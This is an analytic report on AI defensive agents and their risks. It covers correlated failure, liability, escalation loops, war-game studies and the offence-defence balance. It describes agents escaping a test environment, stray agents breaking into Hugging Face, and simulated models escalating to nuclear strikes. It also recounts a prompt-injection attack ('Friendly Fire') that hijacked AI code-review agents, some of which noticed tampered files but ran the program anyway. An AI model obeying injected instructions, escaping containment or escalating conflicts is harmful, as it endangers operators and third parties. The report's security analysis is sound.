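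ITPro reports that both agents used their standard configuration, but in modes that let them approve their own commands. The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked unchanged on two other Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports repeated successes but gives no success rate. In some runs, newer models noticed that files didn't match what they should have been but ran the program anyway. A real attacker would also have to get the altered software to a defender, which is realistic because attackers have tampered with popular software packages before.

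AI Now concludes that AI agents are "not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security domains". It argues that better training can't fully solve the problem, because language models can't reliably separate the material they read from the instructions they should follow. Many security researchers accept that a model may be deceived and try to limit the consequences instead. AI Now doubts that the three main ways of doing this are enough.

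One safeguard is to separate privileges. An agent that reads untrusted software can return a verdict but can't run or install anything, so an attacker who hijacks it can only make it return a false verdict. AI Now replies that removing an agent's ability to run commands also removes much of its usefulness, and that nobody should base a safety-critical decision on a verdict that an attacker may control. But a false "safe" verdict leaves an operator no worse off than no review would, as long as the operator still runs its other checks. A false "dangerous" verdict can hurt a third party, such as a developer whose harmless software nobody will install.

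Another is to run the agent on an isolated, disposable machine that holds no passwords or valuable files. AI Now points out that a malicious program can attack the isolation itself, and cites two flaws found in 2026 in the isolation software for Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI's agents also escaped from a supposedly closed test environment that July. Friendly Fire didn't attempt an escape, so it is evidence against working without isolation, but not that isolation fails. An attacker who also needs a flaw in the isolation will succeed less often.

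Human approval is the third safeguard, and AI Now's doubts about it are the most convincing. Approving every command uses up most of the time the agent was supposed to save, and the person doing it may soon start approving from habit. People without security training may not recognise an attack even if they look carefully. Approval is more useful for a few important decisions, such as whether to install the inspected software on a hospital's servers, provided the person sees evidence from outside the agent.

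AI Now makes a strong case against letting an agent that approves its own commands inspect untrusted software on a valuable machine. Its case for keeping agents out of critical defence altogether is weaker, because a small hospital may have nobody else to inspect its software. AI Now also argues that claims about AI's ability to attack are still unsubstantiated, which is hard to maintain after the break-in at Hugging Face.

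### When every defender makes the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a defender with a 1% chance per year of wrongly shutting down the hospital's network for a day. If the defenders fail independently, about ten hospitals a year lose their networks, usually on different days, and their neighbours can take the patients. If the defenders all run on one model and always fail together (correlated failure), the average is still ten shutdowns a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 hospitals lose their networks on the same day, when no neighbour can help.

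A hospital may not know that it shares this risk, because ten security companies can sell differently named products that all query the same model. An overnight update from the model's provider may change every product at once, even if each hospital carefully tests its own software. A hospital could ask its supplier to keep the old version available until the hospital has tested the new one.

Buying from different model companies helps only if their models make different mistakes. The Friendly Fire attack worked unchanged on models from two competing companies. One attack can't show how often attacks carry over like this, but it is a reason not to treat a second company's model as a fully independent check. A second defender that uses fixed rules, or a person who examines the original evidence, is more likely to make different mistakes.

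One defender's error can also spread to systems that made no mistake. Jenkins and colleagues want developers to study such chains of errors before deployment, including cases where one agent's failure causes agents that depend on it to fail. If the hosting company's defender wrongly marks the bakery's ordering agent as hostile, the flour supplier's agent may refuse its orders and the bank's agent may hold its payments. Correcting the error won't help the bakery much unless the correction also reaches the supplier and the bank.

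Using a variety of defenders has drawbacks. A hospital with three defenders has three products to maintain, each with its own flaws, while a company that finds a fault in a shared model can fix it for everyone. Variety is therefore most valuable where a simultaneous failure would do the most harm, as among hospitals in one city. Each hospital also needs a way to treat patients when its defender has locked the network, even if that means using paper records and telephones.

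### Who can be made to pay?

An AI agent has no money and can't be sued. SC Media's *Seven controls enterprise teams need in place* argues that responsibility will fall on the organisations and people that designed, deployed and operated the agent. Courts and insurers will ask who authorised the agent, what access it had, which safeguards the company had tested and how quickly the company could stop it.

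The answers to those questions may involve several companies. The hosting company may have rented its defender from a security firm, which rented the model from an AI developer and connected it to another company's tools. Jenkins and colleagues say European law already gives duties to the providers and users of AI systems, but it assigns those duties by role, and the roles don't fit neatly onto one agent assembled by several companies. The logs that would show whose part failed may also belong to a company the injured person has never dealt with.

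The bakery has a contract with its host, which may limit its claim to a refund of the monthly fee. People without a contract usually have to prove negligence, and American and English courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim for harm caused by defective software without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A patient could therefore claim for an injury caused by a defective defender shutting down a hospital's equipment, but the directive would not cover a bakery's lost sales.

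The CrowdStrike outage shows that suing can be much easier for a customer than for a third party. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta Air Lines, a CrowdStrike customer, proceed with most of its lawsuit. The same year a federal judge in Texas dismissed a claim by stranded passengers because a law on airline regulation barred it.

Deception makes blame even harder to assign, because the attacker is the most obvious person to blame but usually the hardest to find. The operator's liability may then depend on whether it should have foreseen the deception. Researchers have publicly demonstrated a prompt injection against defenders, so operators will find it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable.

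### What would notice, appeal and compensation require?

An operator can't notify the people it has harmed unless it knows who they are. OpenAI's experience with its own stray agents suggests that identifying them can take months. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by 26 September 2026, more than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them, and that it expected to find more. A defender should therefore record every outside account, address or machine at the time it acts on it. Agent identifiers would also help, because they show whom to contact.

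A useful notice would identify the operator, describe what the defender did and when, and explain how to object. It need not reveal which clue triggered the action, since an attacker could use that to avoid detection next time. If the notice could help an attacker escape, the operator could delay it for a fixed period. No-IP's customers got no notice and had to work out for themselves why their cameras had stopped working.

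An appeal needs a person who can see the evidence and reverse the decision. European data protection law gives individuals a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but it doesn't give that right to companies such as the bakery. If one in twenty users objected, the platform in the earlier example, which wrongly flagged 9,999 sessions a day, would receive about 500 appeals a day. At ten minutes each, those would take ten full-time reviewers. An operator that can't afford that many reviewers could let the defender take only actions that expire unless someone renews them, so that most mistakes end without an appeal.

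Compensation is hardest to get when the harm is small for each person but large in total. Few people would hire a lawyer over three days without a camera. The settlement between Microsoft and No-IP ended the companies' dispute, but customers kept asking who would pay for their losses. One suggested that Microsoft should pay $10 a day for each customer whose service was disabled. For 1.8 million customers over three days, that would have come to $54 million. Liability on that scale would have given Microsoft a strong reason to test the filter first.

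Courts could require some of this money in advance. A company that wants an emergency order in an American federal court generally has to post security, which pays the other side if the order was wrong. No-IP could benefit from this rule, but its customers weren't parties to the case. A court could ask for a larger sum and reserve part of it for third parties.

Fixed payments would also make operators more careful about whom they block, just as a bank refuses fewer legitimate transactions when it bears the cost of refusing them. If the fixed payments were too high, operators might leave real attackers alone, so an operator should also face some liability for attacks it negligently misses. Insurance can cover occasional mistakes by unrelated defenders, because many premiums pay for a few claims. It works less well if a thousand hospitals claim on the same day. An insurer could refuse to cover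 such an event, or charge less to hospitals that use different models and install updates in stages.

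## Can opposing agents escalate a conflict that nobody wanted?

A defender working exactly as its operator intended can also do harm through escalation, in which each side's response provokes a stronger one from the other. Suppose a shop's defender mistakes a price-comparison agent for an attacker and blocks 10 of its accounts. The agent opens 15 new ones to catch up on its work. The defender treats this as a larger attack and blocks 30 accounts, some of which belong to ordinary customers.

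If one side responds with *a* times the other's last move, and the other responds with *b* times, each full round multiplies the conflict by *ab*, so a first move of size *x* grows to *x*(*ab*)ⁿ after *n* rounds. The conflict grows if *ab* is greater than one and dies out if it is less than one. The shop's defender responds with twice what it sees and the other agent with one and a half times, so *ab* is 3 and the number of blocked accounts triples every round.

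### Two sellers and a book about flies

In spring 2011, two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the cause, as he recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Multiplied together, the two factors are about 1.268, so the price rose by about 27% a day and doubled every three days. At that rate, a $135 book would reach $23.7 million in 51 days.

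Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that the rival didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it had to charge more. But neither program had an upper limit. The price peaked on 18 April, and the next day profnath's fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed. The rival's program then dropped its price to $134.97.

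Profnath always charged less than bordeebook, yet the price still rose steeply. To stop the rise by itself, profnath would have had to charge less than 79% of bordeebook's price (1 ÷ 1.270589). Similarly, a defender that answers an attack with slightly less force than it received can still be part of an escalating conflict.

The formula assumes that the multiples stay fixed. Real opponents change their behaviour, run out of money or lose interest, so the formula is better at predicting whether a conflict will start to grow than how large it will get.

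### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their summary.

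At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells very rapidly, probably bought the first contracts and soon wanted to sell them. Within about four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts but reduced their holdings by only about 2,000. The fund's program sold faster because volume had risen, although few buyers had appeared who would keep the contracts. The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds.

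In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the transactions of every account in that market and found that the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. Nobody had to panic for this loop to form, and nobody was attacking anyone else. Ordinary programs reinforced one another because one responded to trading volume and the others produced it.

Automation was only part of the cause. Worries about European government debt had already unsettled the market, and buyers' orders for these contracts had shrunk by 55% since the morning. But speed made a large difference. The same fund company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using a mix of manual trading and programs that accounted for price and time. In May, the program people had chosen sold that many in 20 minutes, which left them little time to reconsider.

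### Blue Security and the spammer

The Israeli company Blue Security ran a campaign that was closer to what a defensive agent might do. Computerwoche's *Spam vigilante spat knocks out blog services* explains that people registered their email addresses on its "Do Not Intrude" list, and a program called Blue Frog tracked the spam they received and automated their complaints to the spammers. If 100,000 members complained about the same message, they could overwhelm a website. *The Blue Frog vs PharmaMaster* describes the service as an attempt to deter spammers in this way.

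In May 2006 a spammer known as PharmaMaster retaliated by sending spam to Blue Security's members and flooding its servers with traffic. Blue Security then pointed its web address at a blog hosted by another company, Six Apart, without warning it, according to Dark Reading's *Blue Security shoots itself and thousands of other people in the foot*. The flood hit Six Apart too, and its blogging services TypePad and LiveJournal went down for nearly eight hours, iTnews' *Blue Security site recovers from attack* reports. Those services hosted millions of blogs whose owners had no part in the dispute.

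Gregg Keizer of TechWeb reported that Eran Reshef, Blue Security's chief executive, admitted that attackers had been flooding the company's internal servers for days but were not attacking its public website when he redirected its address. Blue Security soon shut down its anti-spam service, according to TechSpot's *Blue Security stops anti spam operations*.

Automation made both sides more powerful, because software sent the complaints and produced the flood. But the harm spread because a spammer chose to retaliate and a chief executive chose to redirect the address. A rule that a person must approve every serious step wouldn't have protected the bloggers, because a person had approved the redirect.

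### What language models do in simulated crises

The pricing programs always applied the same multiples, but an agent running on a language model can respond mildly one day and violently the next. Researchers have studied this mainly by having models play national leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight invented countries over 14 days. In each run, one language model played all eight leaders, who chose among 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began in calm, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. They scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

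All the models escalated at the start, even when nobody had attacked, and none clearly de-escalated later. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. All the models built up their armed forces, although disarmament was an option and brought benefits such as political stability. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.1 to 0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%. In one run, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack to eliminate a rival's new nuclear weapons.

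These models are long out of date, but Xu and colleagues (2025) found comparable results with 12 newer ones, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed of the later experiments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers across 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides acted at the same time, so each had to guess what the other would do. Each side announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

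No model ever gave way or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they produced compliance. When both sides' threats were credible, the conflict escalated faster, contrary to deterrence theory. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

There are good reasons to doubt that such games predict real behaviour. Rivera and colleagues warn that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. In Payne's tournament every game produced a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout, which suggests that the rules left little room for a peaceful draw. Adding a deadline also changed the results sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75%. A model's play in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of how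 it would act in another.

More realistic settings help only partly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applied the design used by Rivera and colleagues to plausible conflict zones, but the decisions still had no real consequences. Few studies compare models with people, as *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) points out. Payne cites one by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts facing the same crisis between the United States and China.

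A bank's defender has no military options, and its operator decides which actions it can take, so the war games can't be used to estimate how often it will escalate. They are still a reason not to assume that a language model will calm a conflict by default. Before letting the defender act on other people's systems, the bank therefore has reason to test it against an opponent that reacts to its actions.

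### How attribution changed the advice in RAND's exercises

RAND gave people a similar problem in its "Robot Insurgency" exercises. It ran the two-hour scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. The participants, 17 of them current or former American officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior security advisers.

At the start, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems, and 26 people were dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected.

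| Suspected attacker | Response the participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| An uncontrolled AI agent | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop it spreading | Essential partner |

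The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help with shared networks. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But not knowing whether more attacks were coming also made them favour more aggressive responses, which raised their multiple in the loop.

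A week later in the story, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. All four groups now considered it vital to cooperate with other countries, including China. They also wanted ways to attack the agents, from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. They still worried that hostile states would exploit the crisis.

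A system that retaliated automatically against China in the first hour would have attacked the country whose help the participants needed a week later. A week is a realistic delay, since OpenAI took about that long after the break-in at Hugging Face to recognise its own agents. However, the participants received a confirmed answer, while real investigators may have to act on a probable one. The exercises also couldn't test whether China would have cooperated, because everyone played an American official.

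### What would slow the loop down?

A pause helped during the flash crash. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software stopped trading in the falling contracts for five seconds. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, traders could still place, change or cancel orders, so buyers had time to return. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

Other pauses that afternoon made matters worse, because many firms' trading programs stopped automatically at the same time and left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades, some at a penny a share, went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), which reprints the regulators' lessons, notes that one firm's withdrawal may do little harm, but many at once can cause a crisis. Defensive agents could cause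 the same problem. If fifty banks' agents, each only being cautious, all halt payments after the same alarm, people can't buy food.

An exchange can halt trading for everyone on it, but nobody can halt both a bank's defensive agent and a fraudster's agent in another country. If only the defender stops, the attacker can continue unopposed. The defender can instead suspend only its actions against outside systems and keep blocking traffic on its own systems. It then takes longer to end the attack, but its protection stays in place.

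Limiting the size of each response allows activity to continue. American stock markets first adopted a rule that paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced it with a system that includes price limits, which block trades outside a set range and allow the rest. According to the SEC's *Research and Analysis* page, a 2017 paper found fewer large, sudden price reversals under this system than before individual stocks had either protection. Other market changes over those years may explain part of the improvement.

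Capping a response relative to an attack is harder than capping the price of a book at $1,000, because both sides have to judge how much harm the other has done. Suppose each side intends to respond with 80% of the harm it received, which should make the conflict die out. If both overestimate that harm by half, each actually responds with 120%, and the conflict grows by 44% every time both sides respond. An absolute cap avoids this problem but slows the defender. A defender that may block only 50 accounts a minute needs 14 minutes to block 700.

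Requiring human approval slows the loop to the speed of the person approving. If each round takes a second and multiplies the conflict by 1.27, the conflict grows tenfold in about ten seconds. If one side must wait ten minutes for approval each round, the same growth takes more than an hour and a half. This assumes that the opponent waits for a response, as bordeebook's program did, but a thief's agent continues stealing while the defender waits for approval.

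Some governments may want to remove humans from the decision to retaliate. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. They expect it to appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. They know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent, and MonsterMind, the American plan for automatic counter-attack, may never have been finished. A dead hand deters only if the other side believes the threat, and in Payne's simulation, believing each other's threats made conflicts worse. The system would also need to identify the attacker correctly without human help, and RAND's participants couldn't identify the attacker even with intelligence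 reports.

A contact channel lets a government ask about an attack before it responds. Participants in all four of RAND's exercises wanted a back channel to China about uncontrolled AI, set up before any crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. According to Axios, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but the channel is too new to judge.

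Such a channel would be most useful after an accident like the ones in Payne's simulation, where only one side knows that it didn't mean to attack. But a government that did mean to attack would also call it an accident, so the other side needs evidence, such as logs it can check or an immediate stop to the activity. Waiting an hour for a reply is reasonable when the defender can block the attack in the meantime, but much less so when the attack is already shutting down power stations. The channel may also fail. In one exercise, participants pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the two governments would need a separate line.

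Criminals like PharmaMaster have little reason to negotiate a truce, but a defender can still contact the people its next move might harm. A call to Six Apart before the redirect would have taken a few minutes and might have kept millions of blogs online.

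## Do attackers or defenders gain more as both automate?

Even when no conflict escalates, better agents on both sides can shift the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing it. For example, if a bank spends $1 million on security, the balance favours the bank when a thief has to spend $3 million to break in, but favours the thief when $300,000 is enough.

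Lohn (2025) doubts that a single figure can describe the balance between attackers and defenders across computer security, because the balance may differ depending on whether it is measured by money spent, damage done or daily inconvenience. Scholars have debated for decades which side has the advantage, and they lean towards attackers but have not reached a consensus. Lohn's paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, therefore covers only how AI might change the balance. He collects nine arguments for each side and concludes that AI will strengthen some and weaken others.

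### The case for each side

A defender's main advantage is that it controls the network under attack. It can remove unneeded services, record any activity it chooses and run a large AI model where the records are kept. An intruder must either work with the little computing power it can use unnoticed or send data out and risk discovery. But attackers can do some of their work, such as searching publicly available software for flaws, on their own computers. Lohn thinks expert-level AI would help small organisations most, since they can't afford skilled staff and have less to defend.

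Layered defences help the defender because an attacker has to get past every layer. Automation helps the attacker make many attempts, and only one has to succeed. Suppose a network has five layers and each stops an intruder 70% of the time. Each attempt then has about a 1 in 400 chance of success (0.3⁵ = 0.0024). An attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 5% chance of getting in, while one whose agents make 1,000 has a 91% chance. If the defender's own AI improves each layer to 90%, the chance over 1,000 attempts falls to 1%. The attempts are treated as independent here, which overstates the attacker's chances, because hundreds of failures should alert somebody. Lohn points out that failures can also expose an attacker's tools and machines.

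The best arguments that automation favours attackers concern organisations more than technology. A hospital has to keep its systems running, so it tests updates and needs approval for changes, while an attacker can try a new tool at once. Faster technology therefore helps attackers more where procedures limit how quickly defenders can adopt it. Attackers can also choose the hospital with the worst defences.

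*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a stronger case that attackers will gain more. It argues that AI could complete attacks in minutes, before people can respond, while many organisations still struggle with basic security. Its claim that defenders need a perfectly secure system goes too far, because several imperfect layers can work well together. Its point about organisations that are slow to adopt defences is harder to answer, which is why *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) concentrates on them. AI could help a large bank more than it helps the bank's attackers and still leave a village school worse off.

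### Why more effort may help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. The argument applies to automation because AI that finds software flaws cheaply has much the same effect as hiring more people to look for them.

In their model, a program contains *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random and defenders find *D*. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders haven't found it, so as long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of useful flaws is:

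*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, each side searches for them independently, and attackers can use only the ones defenders miss. If each side finds 100, attackers can use 90, and if each finds 200, they can use 160. The number of usable flaws peaks at 250 when each side finds 500, then falls because defenders have found most of what attackers find. If each side finds 800 instead of 400, the number of usable flaws drops from 240 to 160, and if each finds all 1,000, none remain.

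The same pattern appears in their model of armies on a border. When troops are few, an attacker can mass them against a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line, there are no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- Full protection of any one point almost always stops an attack there.
- Defenders can eventually protect every point fully.
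- At some lower level of spending, attackers are likely to find a gap.
- One breach is enough to do real harm, and an attack that fails at every point does almost none.

They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because a ship's defensive missiles would interfere with one another. If so, adding missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker.

Whether software meets this condition depends partly on how fast developers add new flaws. In the model they add none, but AI now writes a great deal of new code. The two sides' discoveries are also unrelated in the model. But if both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders.

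Nobody knows how far along this curve the world is, but the overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find would help in estimating it. If each side has found 100 flaws in a program at random and 10 are the same, the program probably has about 1,000, and more searching by both sides will help attackers for some time. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2017 RAND study which suggested that attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, but that evidence was inconclusive and predates today's AI tools.

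### What the tests of attacking agents show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models by the length of hacking task they can complete alone, counted in the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from an estimate of eight months made three months earlier. At the newer rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year instead of nearly tripling. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

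These estimates are rough because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them. AISI also capped how much text a model could process on each task, so the estimates understate what an attacker with a bigger budget could do.

AISI also tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. But the network was weakly defended. Nobody responded to the attack and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

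A harder test range, Zero Energy, followed within months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

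Zero Energy answers the objection that AI can break only into networks with weak security, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion, although the machines ran automatic protection software. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on computer security, said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

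The router mistake is encouraging for defenders in one respect, because a model exploited a flaw that AISI had overlooked despite building the range with specialist help. A firm can run a similar model on its own network to look for such flaws before an attacker does. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise like this on the institute's own cloud systems.

Few experiments have put AI attackers against active AI defenders. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had AI agents attack and defend computers at the same time in 23 contests. Defending agents patched a flaw in 54.3% of cases, and attacking agents gained access in 28.3%. But the defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when the researchers counted only defences that kept the service running, and to 15.2% when a defence had to prevent every intrusion. Neither lower rate differed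 significantly from the attackers'. The agents are now old and the sample is small, but the result supports Lohn's point that the need to keep systems running holds defenders back.

Real attacks are also becoming more common. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Attacks may have grown less than reports, since victims may have become quicker to suspect AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says the NCSC believes the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply. If so, defenders' first task is to fix the flaws they already know about.

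### How long repairs take

Attackers are exploiting newly disclosed flaws sooner. Google's security firm Mandiant estimated that, for flaws that were exploited, the average time from a patch's release to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Organisations install patches much more slowly. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and that about 8% remained open after a year.

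Both figures predate the strongest AI models, and attackers have probably become faster since. Haigh now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days. Lohn sees an opportunity for defenders, because AI could save a lot of time for one that takes 55 days but can't save much for attackers, who are already fast.

AI has made the early stages of repair much faster. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. The average task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11.

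A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, and the outages of November 2026 suggest that many organisations can't yet test and install patches as fast as AI finds flaws. Lohn suggests that AI could also help with this step by predicting which updates will cause trouble. He also mentions live patching, which repairs a program without restarting it, so a hospital could patch at midday.

### What early access is worth

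Defenders could gain time if they received the best flaw-finding models before attackers did. Suppose such a model shows them 1,000 flaws *L* months before attackers can find the same ones, and that they repair half of the remaining flaws every *h* months. When the attackers catch up, the number still open is:

1,000 × (½)^(*L*/*h*)

| Time to repair half (*h*) | Open after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
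|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 63 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 months | 250 | 88 | 31 |
| 6 months | 630 | 445 | 315 |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, which gives an idea of how long the lead might be. For models released from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The lower figure comes from short tasks and the higher one from a simulated network, which AISI considers weaker evidence. The estimate also doesn't show how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026, and defenders would have longer if that jump is hard to copy.

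Only the ratio of *L* to *h* matters in this model, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the lead. To repair 99% of the flaws within a four-month lead, defenders would have to fix half of the remaining ones every 18 days. With a seven-month lead, they could take 32 days. Verizon's figure of 55 days is close to the two-month row, but it covers only the time organisations take after a patch exists and excludes the time needed to write it.

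The risk from open flaws also depends on where they are. If the 1,000 flaws are in 1,000 different firms, a two-month repair time and a four-month lead protect 750 firms. If they are all in one firm's network, that firm still has 250 open flaws, and an attacker may need only one. Such a firm should therefore start with the flaws that an intruder could reach from the internet, rather than repair them in random order.

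The model's assumptions favour defenders in several ways. It assumes a constant rate of repair, but organisations don't fix flaws at a constant rate. If they fixed half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, only 1% would be open after a year, compared with the 8% that Verizon found. Many of the flaws still open by then are probably in old equipment that is hard to update. Developers also keep adding flaws. If they add 50 a month and defenders discover these at once, the number of open flaws settles no lower than about 144 when defenders take two months to fix half of them, or 433 when they take six.

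Attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model. The state-backed group behind the September 2025 campaign used Anthropic's own agent, and criminals can steal a customer's account. A published patch can also end defenders' lead early for anyone who hasn't installed it, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Early access is still useful, but it matters who receives it, since a firm that takes six months to fix flaws gains little from a four-month lead.

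### Why automation leads to an arms race

In an arms race, each side's improvements force the other to spend more, and neither may end up safer. Computer security has long worked this way, and AI strengthens several of the causes.

Attackers and defenders learn from each other. An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw that was fixed, and an AI agent can do this for every patch on the day it appears. A firm that delays installing a patch may therefore be in more danger after the patch is released than before. Lohn notes that defenders also watch hacking forums and study the tools that criminals share. But defenders usually have to announce a repair to millions of users, while a criminal can keep a new method secret until he uses it.

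Attack and defense also require largely the same skills. An agent that can find flaws to repair them has most of what it needs to exploit them. Releasing a defensive agent without attack tools helps prevent misuse, but someone who steals the underlying model can add their own.

Costs rise most for those who can't keep up with others' defences. Suppose a thief can attack 10 of 100 similar shops each month and chooses the easiest. If 50 shops buy better defences, he commits just as many thefts among the other 50, whose monthly risk rises from 10% to 20%. If the thief's agents can attack every shop, all 50 weaker shops are in danger every month. Each of them then has a strong reason to buy better defences, even if it can barely afford them. Repairing software that all 100 shops use doesn't shift attacks from some shops to others, which is a good reason for governments and large companies to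 pay for shared repairs.

States also face pressure to automate both attack and defence. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls on the United States to accelerate both to achieve "cyber overmatch", meaning a lasting lead over its rivals. Booz Allen, an American government contractor, has a commercial interest in that advice. Its concern about attacks on critical infrastructure is reasonable, but a rival government can use the same argument to justify building attacking agents. Neither government can easily verify that the other's agents are only for defence.

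*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that a moderate advantage for attackers is worse for states than either a strong defence or a very strong attack. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When defence is strong, a few arms are enough to deter an attack. When attack is very strong, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. When attackers have a moderate advantage, states need large arsenals to keep the peace, and the wars that do break out are large.

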